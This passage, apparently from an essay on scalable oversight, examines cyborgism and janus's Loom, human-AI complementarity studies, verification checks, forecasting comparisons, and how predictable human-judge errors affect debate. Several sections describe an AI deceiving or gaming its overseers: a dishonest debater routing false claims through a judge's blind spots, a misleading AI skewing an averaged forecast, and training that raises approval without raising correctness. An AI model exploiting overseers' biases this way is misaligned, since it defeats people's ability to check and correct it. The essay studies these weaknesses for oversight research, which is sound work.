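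It also reports that users in one research programme generated five to ten continuations at each point near the start, and fewer than three once the text had a clear direction. They could also vary the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Values from 0.5 to just above 1 worked best, and values above 1.5 produced mostly gibberish. One suggestion is to explore with a base model, then give the most promising branches to a model trained as an assistant, which usually reasons and recalls facts more reliably.

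### How much a choice contributes

Information theory gives an upper limit on this kind of steering. Picking one of eight continuations supplies at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because three yes-or-no answers can identify one item out of eight. Fifty such choices supply at most 150 bits, enough to single out one path among 8⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵.

A person's choices in Loom supply only a small part of the information in the text. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines that information as −log p, where p is the probability that the model would write the text without human input. The human share is the fraction by which this quantity falls when the model is given the human's input. Suppose each continuation in Loom is 60 tokens long and each token carries 3 bits on average. After fifty choices, the text has 3,000 tokens and 9,000 bits, of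 which the choices supply at most 150 bits, or 1.7%. At the same rate, the person could supply 150 bits by writing 50 tokens, or one or two sentences.

Choosing one of eight continuations often supplies less than the maximum of 3 bits. If four of them would have served equally well, rejecting the other four supplies only 1 bit. If all eight are nearly the same in meaning, the choice hardly matters. Doubling the number of continuations raises the maximum by only one bit and doubles the reading. janus usually generates fewer than five continuations but sometimes generates up to about 100, and even a choice among 100 supplies less than 7 bits.

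Choosing often is much more efficient than choosing once at the end. Suppose a good argument needs three successive steps, and the model has a one in ten chance of producing each. Someone who generates only complete arguments will need about 1,000 of them on average to find a good one, while choosing after each step reduces this to about 30 short passages.

A small share of the information in a text can also determine its most important point, such as whether a report recommends a drug, which is a single bit. Xie and colleagues found that their measure agreed with human annotators on 96% of 1,500 pairs of texts, but they included only pairs on which the measure showed a clear difference. The human input in those tests was a draft, a summary, a title or a subject, so the results provide little evidence about choosing among branches.

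A disagreement over janus's essay *language ex machina* shows what a person can and can't achieve by selecting from a model's output. The base model code-davinci-002 wrote nearly all of the essay, starting from a heading and the mark that opens a quotation. janus chose the branches and made occasional small edits, and considers the content "very much due to me". Some readers found the essay profound. One critic called it curated babble, pointed to links that led nowhere and an invented quotation attributed to the physicist Richard Feynman, and questioned a story that the ancient Greeks trained a goose to peck at tokens representing numbers.

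janus had warned readers that not everything in the essay was true, and both sides may be partly right. Fifty choices can lead a text to a theme the person had in mind. But each choice accepts a whole passage, and false details come with it unless the person checks them one by one. For oversight, those details matter more than the theme.

### What the person can and can't inspect

A finished answer is one path through the tree and doesn't show where it could have gone differently. In Loom, the doctor can generate eight continuations from the point where the text names an enzyme. If they name five different enzymes, the confident choice in the original answer was largely luck. The doctor can also remove an assumption from the text and regenerate the rest to see whether the conclusion depends on it. One version of Loom colours each token by the probability the model gave it. Kees and janus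 suggest also showing how early in the network's layers a prediction settles, which might indicate how easy the prediction was.

Eight continuations show only a small part of what the model could write. One that the model would write 5% of the time will be missing from all eight about two times in three. The research tool *generAItor* (2024) displays a different kind of tree, made by beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most likely sequences at each step. Beam search finds the main alternatives more systematically, but it leaves out the unlikely ones that people in the cyborgism community often value most.

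Neither kind of tree shows why the model assigns a high probability to a continuation. Branches that agree can also be wrong, since all eight may repeat a mistake that is common in the training data.

*The Compleat Cybornaut* acknowledges that the method works better for people who already know the subject, because users have to notice invented facts and contradictions. It also says that some domains tolerate more variation than others. An unexpected turn need not harm a story, but a single false claim can ruin a scientific paper and may lead the model to continue as if it were writing a bad one. Most questions that call for oversight also tolerate little variation. The doctor can reject a molecule that contradicts known pharmacology, but may have no basis for choosing between two that both look plausible. In a debate, an opponent would at least have a reason to find the difference between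 them.

### How janus describes the practice

The essay's most detailed evidence is janus's own account, an enthusiast's testimony with no comparison or independent check. It begins in the summer of 2020 with AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that was then the only public way to use GPT-3. At first, the historical scenes janus set up quickly turned into science fiction or psychological horror. To keep the characters consistent, janus had to retry, shorten or edit any output that didn't fit, waiting about 15 seconds for each attempt.

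janus then wrote a program that ran many copies of the game at once and displayed up to a dozen continuations side by side. By this account, the quality rose so sharply that janus almost believed the company had replaced the model. Occasional insights became chains of insight. In one story, a character described a "Loom of Time" for weaving possible worlds together, and when janus steered the story towards that idea, the model produced an operating manual for it. janus built the real Loom after getting direct access to GPT-3.

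The largest of the resulting trees is about 10,000 pages long, and its longest branch is about 300. An idea about AI safety might appear in a story, an instruction manual or an imagined discussion between researchers. janus develops the scene by choosing what happens next, usually making another choice within a paragraph, and rarely asks the model a question.

janus writes that GPT-3 was too weak to be of much direct help with alignment research, and that the intensive work lasted only about six months. The main benefit was a better understanding of language models. For example, janus wrote in 2020 about getting models to reason step by step, two years before the technique became widely known. This supports the claim that working closely with a model helps people notice how it behaves, but it is much weaker evidence that the method helps them reach correct answers about anything else.

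### Who is steering

Kees and janus describe thinking as a path of many small movements. In an agent, preferences influence the path at critical points, and those influences add up to a purpose. A base model has no coordinating preferences of its own, so in a cyborg only the person's preferences should give the path a direction. They contrast this with a genie, which takes an order and decides for itself how to carry it out.

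David Krueger, an AI researcher, objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls the cyborg they are part of. Control might lie with the person, the machine or something in between, and he thought only the first was likely to be safe. One person who replied agreed that the programme depends on answering this question. Someone else expected a different failure, in which the combination develops a goal that neither the person nor the model had before. The essay acknowledges the risk of building systems in which the person is no longer the source of agency, partly because researchers have no precise definition of agency to check against.

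Another commenter liked the proposal but thought it was false to say without qualification that the human does the steering. Characters in the model's contributions also do some of it when they pursue goals and try to persuade. The theory in *Simulators* allows for this. Even if the model has no stake in a character's goals, the character's arguments can persuade the reader to adopt them.

Accounts from people who had tried the method gave some support to this doubt. One said they stopped sensing a barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text, much as a player stops noticing the controller in a video game. This left them open to being hurt by what the characters said. Another reported feeling more like themselves when working this way. janus had designed interfaces to produce this closeness, but found that seeing several continuations at once also gave some distance, because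 it showed how arbitrary each one was.

janus also expects the purpose of a session to change while it is under way. That may be a sign of good thinking, since people often learn what they want by exploring. But if the text helps to change the purpose, the fact that the person made every choice doesn't establish that the person's original preferences directed the result. An experiment could make the question more tractable. Researchers could ask people with different views to develop the same opening, and see whether the finished texts differ in line with those views or drift towards the same conclusions. Convergence would suggest that the model was doing much of the steering, at least if the conclusions had no better claim to be true.

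### How the programme could fail

Kees and janus name three ways in which the programme could fail to help, one of which is that it makes no real difference. They hope to make new kinds of thinking possible, not just to speed up existing work, and those new kinds of thinking may turn out to be infeasible.

Cyborgism might also turn into ordinary work on making AI more capable, which it was meant to replace. The essay compares the problem to making a missile more accurate. A better shape and a better launcher help only up to a point because of the wind. Installing a computer that corrects the missile's course helps much more, but it hands over part of the aiming. In cyborgism, a record of which branches people choose is a record of human judgement, and it would be tempting to use it to train a model to make those choices itself. Some of the essay's long-term ideas come close to this, such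 as adapting a model to match one person's thinking. The essay calls those plans extremely speculative and admits that they could slide into capabilities work.

"Cyborgism" gives as its greatest worry that better tools for safety researchers would also help everyone else who builds AI. It considers avoiding public demonstrations, making the tools hard to use without training, and keeping the code private. It expects these barriers to work less well the better the tools are, and says researchers must be ready to abandon a research direction if it becomes too dangerous.

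A commenter argued that keeping a person involved limits how much cyborgism can speed up research. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, a model that instantly does a fraction p of the work makes the whole task at most 1/(1 − p) times as fast. Handing over half the work at most doubles the speed, and handing over 90% makes the task at most ten times as fast. The commenter would have been very surprised if cyborgism raised the pace of research by even 50%, which would require the model to take over at least a third of the work.

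In Loom, much of the person's work is reading. Eight continuations of 45 words each take about a minute and a half to read at 240 words a minute, so fifty choices take 75 minutes and produce 2,250 words. A faster model would not shorten that time. Another participant replied that the slowness also limits how much damage a badly directed cyborg could do. Accepting slower work to limit damage is reasonable in oversight, where speed isn't the main aim, but it puts the method at a disadvantage against anyone willing to let the model run alone.

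### From 2023 to 2026

Two training programmes for safety researchers, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, included work on cyborgism in 2023. One aim was a library of openings for different subjects, so that knowledgeable users wouldn't have to spend hours getting useful text from a base model. The *Cyborgism* sequence of posts grew to include *The Compleat Cybornaut*, two posts on using the method for philosophy, and others on collective identity and on conversation.

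Later work kept the early interest in close contact with models but went well beyond the original plan of using Loom to speed up alignment research. Posts filed under *Cyborgism* on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research discussion, include a series on interface design and a model of the psychology of language models. *Pantheon Interface*, from July 2024, links back to the original essay, as does an April 2026 conversation with a group called Anima Labs about the phenomenology of digital minds, meaning what experience is like for them, if they have any.

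Access to suitable models has also changed. janus worked mainly with davinci and code-davinci-002, which OpenAI has since withdrawn from general use. Meta, DeepSeek and other developers have published the weights of some base models, so people with enough computing power can run them. But companies generally offer their strongest closed models only after training them as assistants or agents, and outsiders can't undo that training.

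The technique doesn't require a base model. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes every language model as a probability distribution over a tree of all the texts it could produce. Some paths through the tree contain the familiar assistant, while others contain refusals, other characters or gibberish. A person can therefore branch an assistant model's output as they would a base model's.

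However, a person may have less to choose from. *The Compleat Cybornaut* describes mode collapse, in which a model trained on human feedback keeps giving similar answers to the same prompt, even at a high temperature. A choice among eight answers carries up to three bits of information, but almost none if the answers are nearly the same. Similarly, Begin and colleagues found that preference training made the errors of different agents more alike.

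The safety argument is weaker for trained agents. Kees and janus claimed that only the person steers because the base model has no coordinating preferences, and they warned that further training makes models more goal-directed. By their definition, someone who works with a trained agent is not a cyborg, however closely they supervise it. Agents also take actions, and a person can't discard a sent email the way they can discard a paragraph, so branching is useful mainly for plans and for actions inside a simulation.

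A recent alternative keeps the branching but moves it to the higher level of conceptual decisions. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang et al., 2026) describes a system that presents an answer as the result of a series of these decisions, which the user can see and change. For the drug question, one decision might be whether to prefer a quick treatment or one with fewer side effects. The system also checks the decisions against the norms of the field. People who used it for philosophy, poetry and labelling data for AI alignment said it helped them see the decisions behind an answer and explore the alternatives.

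This takes far less reading than choosing every paragraph, and it suits models that follow instructions. But the study recorded what users thought of the system, not whether their conclusions became more accurate. The person must also rely on the model's own account of which decisions its answer depends on, and that account may leave out the most important one. A branch in Loom, by contrast, is text the model actually wrote from that point.

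## What people and AI achieve together

In cyborgism, as Kees and janus defined it, people steer a base model. No controlled test appears to have compared the results with those of people or models working alone. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with classifiers, assistants and forecasting programs. Most of these systems give the person a finished answer to accept or change, whereas someone using Loom makes a choice every few sentences. The experiments do, however, test cyborgism's assumption that a person and an AI do better together than apart.

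*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people and AI did alone and together, which gave 370 comparisons. To combine tests with different scoring systems, the paper used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

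People with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Using only the stronger of the two would therefore have given better measured results on average.

### Knowing when to overrule

Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Suppose a person answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, an AI answers 80 correctly, and their errors are unrelated. The questions then divide as follows.

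| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 |
| Person wrong | 24 | 6 |

If the person always knew whose answer to take, the pair would score 94. A person who always keeps their own answer scores 70, one who always defers to the AI scores 80, and one who tosses a coin whenever only one of them is right scores 75 on average. To beat 80, the person must correct more mistakes than they introduce by overruling the AI. Correcting the AI on 7 of the 14 questions where only the person was right gains 7 points, but overruling it on 7 of the 24 questions where only the AI was right cancels that gain.

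In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the person made the final decision. When people were better than the AI at the task, the pair usually did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair usually did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The researchers think people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

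One experiment used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The second result is bad news for oversight, because people most need help when the AI is better at the task than they are.

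The kind of task mattered too. In about 85% of the comparisons, the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, and the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.27). In the 34 comparisons where people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the pair did better on average (g = 0.19). That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating something takes an idea, which a person can supply, and a lot of routine filling-in, which an AI can do.

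This is the most encouraging result for cyborgism, because steering a base model is a form of creating. It offers less support for cyborgism as a method of oversight, because an overseer who has to accept or reject a finished answer is making a decision. People can also write a better essay with an AI's help without noticing the false claims in it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 420 papers that were nearly all new. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's score alone, so more than nine in ten can't be used to tell whether the person was needed.

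In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis found the same, but only three of its experiments had assigned the parts in advance, and the gain could have been due to chance. Neither analysis can show that dividing the work caused the improvement. The 2026 analysis also covers only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the models in it are probably well behind current ones.

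### Checking AI output with AI help

Early studies of people checking answers with AI help gave conflicting results. In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with a model did better than the model alone. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a 2024 model that points out flaws in AI output, did better than individual people. But Jain and colleagues say that people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone, and that such critics tend to invent more flaws as they find more real ones.

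In their fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues gave people the sentences on which the AI had low confidence, and also tested which kinds of help were useful for checking them. The AI had rated each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence counted as low if its most common verdict made up no more than 62% of the ratings. Different groups of people saw different parts of the AI's work.

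They measured two kinds of mistake. Under-reliance is when a person still gives the wrong answer even though the AI's verdict is right. Over-reliance is when people do worse with the AI's help than without it in cases where the AI is wrong.

Without help, people were right on 71.3% of the uncertain sentences that the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had judged wrongly. With the AI's search results and selected quotations, they were right on 79.3% and 64.0% respectively. This was the only kind of help that significantly raised accuracy overall. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right on 86% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, but they did significantly worse than unaided people on those it had judged wrongly, even when warned that it could be mistaken.

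Jain and colleagues also showed people two AI-written cases for opposite verdicts, much like a single round of debate. This didn't help when the AI was right or hurt when it was wrong, and the researchers think people may have ignored the arguments.

The combination of people and AI was right 91.3% of the time when people saw the quotations, up from 89.3% when they had no help. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since some of the people who saw the quotations may have done the task before. In a later round, the combination reached 90.3% with practised raters who had no help. By then the quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made people less accurate. The researchers chose the 62% threshold partly because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gains might be slightly smaller on new ones.

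#### Harder and more varied tasks

Fact-checking may have been an unusually favourable case. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions from nine sources, including long stories, specialist science and conversations in which someone may be lying. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority vote of the human raters was right 49.9% of the time. Choosing between their answers according to confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers out of 952 than GPT-5-mini gave alone.

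People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones. On the questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, so the difference between it and people with help was less than one question on a test set of 122. Most of people's improvement came from accepting correct suggestions. Where the AI was wrong, they improved by only 5.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

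Xu and colleagues also had the AI split each question into subtasks and give people the ones it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories and 10 points on fact-finding, but did not improve deception detection. The researchers suspect that the subtasks concerned what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

Shi and colleagues chose safety-related tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate, which left more room for improvement. The majority vote of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have been right 78.0% of the time. People's errors were also less correlated with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's were with those of Google's Gemini (0.60). A person's answer was therefore more useful as a second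 opinion than another model's.

The researchers had difficulty finding a rule that exploited this. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone.

People became less useful for correcting the AI when it helped them. The table compares three groups: people who had no help, people who saw three possible answers from Sonnet, and people who worked through subtasks that Gemini had already mostly answered. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

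| Help | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 36.7 (Sonnet), 36.2 (Gemini) |
| Three possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7 | 20.6 |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5 | 21.8 |

People who used Gemini's subtasks were more accurate overall, but they also agreed with Gemini more often, whether it was right or wrong. Measuring only their accuracy would have made the help look successful. With Sonnet's suggestions, the share of all questions on which people could have corrected Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%.

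The same thing happened when people judged detailed plans made by AI agents. Unaided people recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for people who saw Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% for those who used Gemini's subtasks. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not prove the help caused these differences. The assistants could not search the web, while the versions of the models used for comparison could on two of the eight datasets.

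In earlier experiments cited by Jain and colleagues, people relied less blindly on AI advice if they had to commit to an answer before seeing it. Expertise might also reduce over-reliance. All three studies recruited their raters through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2026 analysis that such workers gained less from AI than other people did. Specialists may therefore benefit more than these results suggest, though none of this evidence shows that they would also be better at catching the AI's mistakes.

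### Checks with a known chance of finding an error

In all these experiments, either the person or a confidence score decided whose answer to trust. Zhang and colleagues propose that the person should instead accept a claim only after it has passed enough checks. In each round, the person chooses a check, the model supplies the details needed to carry it out, and the person performs it. The person rejects the claim if it fails any check or if the rounds run out before it has passed enough of them.

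A check counts as evidence only if it has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, no matter how the model answers. The person therefore never has to judge whether the model sounds convincing. Clarifying questions don't count as evidence, but they can help the person decide what to check next.

Matrix multiplication is one example. Suppose a model claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. Repeating the multiplication by hand would take far too long, but a person can use a shortcut called Freivalds' check. They pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes much less arithmetic. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong C has at most a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%) of passing five such checks, provided the person makes no mistakes.

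People make mistakes, so each additional check is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If a person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, a true claim passes five checks about 90% of the time, but fifty only 36% of the time. Zhang and colleagues derive how many checks keep the risks of rejecting true claims and accepting false ones acceptably low, given the person's effort, expertise and fatigue. They show that several small checks can succeed where one large check would be too demanding to do reliably.

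Many claims have no test as efficient as Freivalds' check. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one of them. Checking one requirement at random finds the broken one 5% of the time. If the organiser picks at random each time, ignoring earlier picks, it takes 59 checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, so checking all 20 is quicker. Fragile arguments cause the same problem in debate. For the drug question, nobody knows of a quick check with any guaranteed chance of exposing a bad molecule.

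Zhang and colleagues have not tested the method with people. In their simulations, a second language model did the checking, on two sets of very hard questions, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. An earlier experiment they cite suggests that people may find even small checks difficult. Each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could spot some invalid arguments, but their views of individual steps varied widely and their combined verdict was unreliable.

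### Forecasting as a record of change

The value of the human contribution can change quickly, and forecasting is a good way to measure this because neither people nor models can look up the answers in advance. Since 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus has several times compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots, on questions about subjects such as company results, elections and wars. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The table gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, where zero means the two teams did equally well.

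| Period | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead over the bots was statistically significant in three of the first four comparisons. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 the lead was far too small to distinguish from chance. Professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked all participants individually, but in spring, nine of the ten professionals had beaten every bot.

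The spring results also show that the two teams were good at different things. According to Metaculus, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots did better than the professionals on questions that asked for a number and worse on the other types, although there were too few questions of each type to be sure.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated. Good Judgment has an interest in the value of human forecasters, but the objection is reasonable, since its research found that teams consistently beat individuals. The Metaculus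 results are stronger evidence on whether AI has caught up because they use new forecasts from both AI and professionals, and combine the professionals' forecasts.

### Averaging people and models

If people and AI are about equally accurate but make different errors, combining them should help. For forecasts, the simplest way is to average the probabilities, which doesn't require anyone to know when to overrule. Let B₁ be the AI's Brier score, B₂ the human score, and D the average squared difference between their probabilities. If the AI's forecast gets a weight of w, the Brier score of the average is

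wB₁ + (1 − w)B₂ − w(1 − w)D.

Lower scores are better, so the last term is the benefit of disagreement. If two forecasters are equally accurate and disagree at least once, the average of their forecasts scores better than either of them. If one is more accurate, adding the other helps only if D is greater than the difference between their scores.

*ForecastGym* (2026) tested this with four models and the prices in prediction markets, which combine the judgements of many traders. The market alone had a Brier score of 0.176, and the average of the four models had a score of 0.219. An equal mix of the two scored 0.189, and a mix that gave the models a weight of 0.2 scored 0.179. These figures imply that D was about 0.034, less than the 0.043 difference between the models and the market, so giving the models any weight would not have improved on the market's score.

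*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, found the opposite. Its system was also less accurate than the market, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone. The formula allows for both outcomes because the benefit of combining forecasts depends on how much they differ as well as how accurate they are. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) similarly notes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can improve a group's forecast more than a stronger one that adds nothing new.

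Metaculus did not score a mixed team in its spring report. In summer, the two teams had nearly equal scores but their results differed considerably from question to question, so an average of their forecasts would probably have beaten both. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, but averaging improves both scores for similar reasons.

Averaging is less useful for oversight, where someone usually has to accept or reject an answer. It also assumes the AI's forecast is honest. An AI trying to mislead people could move the average just by stating a more extreme probability.

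### Forecasting with an AI assistant

Other experiments let people consult an AI while forecasting. In *AI-augmented predictions*, 991 people answered six forecasting questions. Some had an assistant designed to give expert advice, and others had one designed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. A control group had a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions. Both assistants made people more accurate than the control group, so the benefit did not depend entirely on good advice, but the experiment can't show what caused it.

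AI help doesn't always improve predictions. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) cites experiments in which using a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a business decision but didn't necessarily make their predictions more accurate, especially when they had little time.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a small pilot in which 78 students and other adults in Berkeley worked in teams of three, with or without one of four language models. Team members forecast events on Polymarket, a prediction market, but each gave their own probability. Ming then sorted the people who had AI into three groups by how they had used it. The table shows Brier scores multiplied by 100, so answering 50% every time would score 25.

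| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | – | 3.5 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Used the model to check an earlier guess | 9 | 31.7 |

Ming calls the most successful group "Cyborgs", but the word here refers to a style of working with an ordinary language model, not to steering a base model. The nine people in that group had an average score of 3.8, where lower is better, while the best models alone scored 4.6. Ming also writes that the group matched or exceeded the market, but its average was slightly worse than the market's 3.5.

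The 42 people with AI scored about 13.6 on average, hardly better than people without it and much worse than the models alone. The nine who used the model to check an earlier guess would have done better by answering 50% to every question. Because Ming defined the groups afterwards, the experiment can't show that reasoning back and forth with the model made people more accurate. Better forecasters may have been more likely to work that way. The participants also discussed the questions in their teams, so their forecasts were not independent, and the analysis probably overstates how certain the differences are.

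General reasoning ability strongly predicted who did well without AI but did not predict who did well with it. Skill at taking other people's perspectives modestly predicted lower error among people with AI (a correlation of −0.32). Ming also gave 30 other people a model that asked them questions and refused to give answers. Nine of them (30%) worked in the "Cyborg" style, compared with 21% of those with an ordinary model, but the difference could easily be chance in groups this small. They rated their satisfaction with the model at about one or two out of ten.

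## Predictable errors of human judges, and what a safety argument must assume

A judge's accuracy measures how often they are right, but not whether their errors are predictable. Random errors tend to cancel out over many verdicts. Systematic errors recur whenever the same kind of question or argument comes up, so collecting more verdicts from the same judge doesn't remove them, and a model that learns from those verdicts can learn to exploit them.

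### Two judges who are right 90% of the time

Suppose every question has one right and one wrong answer. One judge errs at random on 10% of verdicts. Another is always wrong on a recognisable 10% of questions, say those about compound interest, and always right on the rest. The table shows the percentage of majority verdicts that are wrong when a developer asks the same judge each question several times.

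| Number of verdicts | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 10 |

Training widens the difference between random and predictable errors. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 when the judge accepts its answer and 0 otherwise. If the judge errs at random 10% of the time, a right answer receives 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1, whatever the question. A model that learns fully from these rewards will always answer correctly, and so becomes more accurate than its judge. But if the judge misunderstands compound interest, wrong answers on that subject always receive 1 and right ones 0, so the same training produces a model that always gets that subject wrong.

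Suppose a judge gets 10% of the steps in debates wrong, and these steps are of a recognisable kind. The errors can affect well over 10% of questions, because a single step can decide a debate. If an argument has 20 steps and each has a 10% chance of being one the judge gets wrong, 88% of arguments contain at least one such step. A dishonest debater can also look for a line of argument that puts its false claim on such a step, instead of relying on chance.

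### What a predictable error does in each design

An honest debater can lead the judge to a false step in her opponent's argument and still lose, because the judge may think the step is true. Her opponent can also attack a true step in her argument that the judge will think is false. Her only protection is to find another argument that avoids such steps, and there may not be one. Irving and colleagues raised this problem in 2018 as belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion instead of by its logic. They expected the best debaters to try to reduce or amplify the judge's bias. This would help if biases are easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise.

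Market making trains a model to predict what people will believe after reading the arguments, so the model learns to reproduce their predictable errors. Suppose a statement is false, but people who have read all the arguments end up 90% confident that it is true. A market maker that predicts 0.9 has a loss of 0.33, while one that predicts 0.1 has a loss of 2.08. Training therefore removes the more truthful prediction. Random error does much less harm. If nine people in ten believe the truth and the tenth believes a falsehood, the best prediction is 0.9 for the truth, and a user who takes the likeliest answer will be right.

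In cyborgism, errors enter the text when the person chooses between branches. Suppose the person accepts a passage with a serious mistake in 2% of choices. After fifty choices, the text has a 64% chance of containing at least one such mistake. If the person missed it because they were tired, they may catch it on a second reading, but if it fits something they wrongly believe, they will probably approve it again. However, a base model that learns nothing from these choices cannot search for the person's weaknesses.

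### How much presentation can change a verdict

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how judges' biases affect debate, though its title comes close to overstating the result. The study used AI-written debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to appeal to a known human bias while keeping to the facts of the story. They did this as often for the truthful side as for the other. Each of 369 people then judged one debate without having read the story.

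The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The researchers tried four kinds of rewriting, with too few judges to show that any one kind worked by itself. They also kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the result shows the effect of selected rhetoric rather than what debaters would ordinarily do. The researchers didn't train the debaters, so the experiment can't show whether training would lead them to such tactics.

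Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues call this a substantial effect of speaking order. But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier. Either way, the figures imply that judges were right only about half the time overall, roughly as often as if they had guessed. This suggests that the debates conveyed little about who was guilty.

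The 88 people who correctly identified the slanted side favored it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People whose explanations concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, though people may have cited physical evidence more often in the stories where it settled the matter. The researchers suggest giving judges a checklist of things to assess before they decide, as some have proposed for courts, but have not tested whether this would help.

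The COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues showed that an opponent still provides some protection. Liu and colleagues showed that presentation still matters when the other side can reply, but they had no condition with a single adviser, so their study doesn't show how much more it would matter without a reply.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* labels the errors in every debate that ended in a wrong verdict, and a debate could have several labels. Judges had missed a clear argument in 38% of these debates and stopped too early in 25%. Such lapses probably differ from person to person, so adding judges might remove them. In 29% of the wrongly decided debates, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition of the judge's, which other judges may well share.

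*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* attributes wrong verdicts more to the debaters than to the judges. The truthful debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, so better debaters should help in such cases. They may not help when the judge can't use a good argument. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* examined 12 logic debates that its strongest AI judge got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge itself had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw.

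AI judges can also err mostly in one direction. In 14 of 20 combinations of models and formats in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, at least 70% of the judge's errors came from accepting a wrong solution. Kenton and colleagues observed judge hacking, which shows that training can exploit such a bias.

The best-known evidence that training does this to human judges is a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues. Approval rose while correctness barely changed, though flaws found by Chandna and colleagues weaken the reading half of the experiment. Wen and colleagues also ran a less well-known version that rewarded models only for correct answers. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the models had learned to pick the right answer without learning to explain it, and raters often marked themselves unsure. A human judge might therefore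 have given the models little credit for the improvement.

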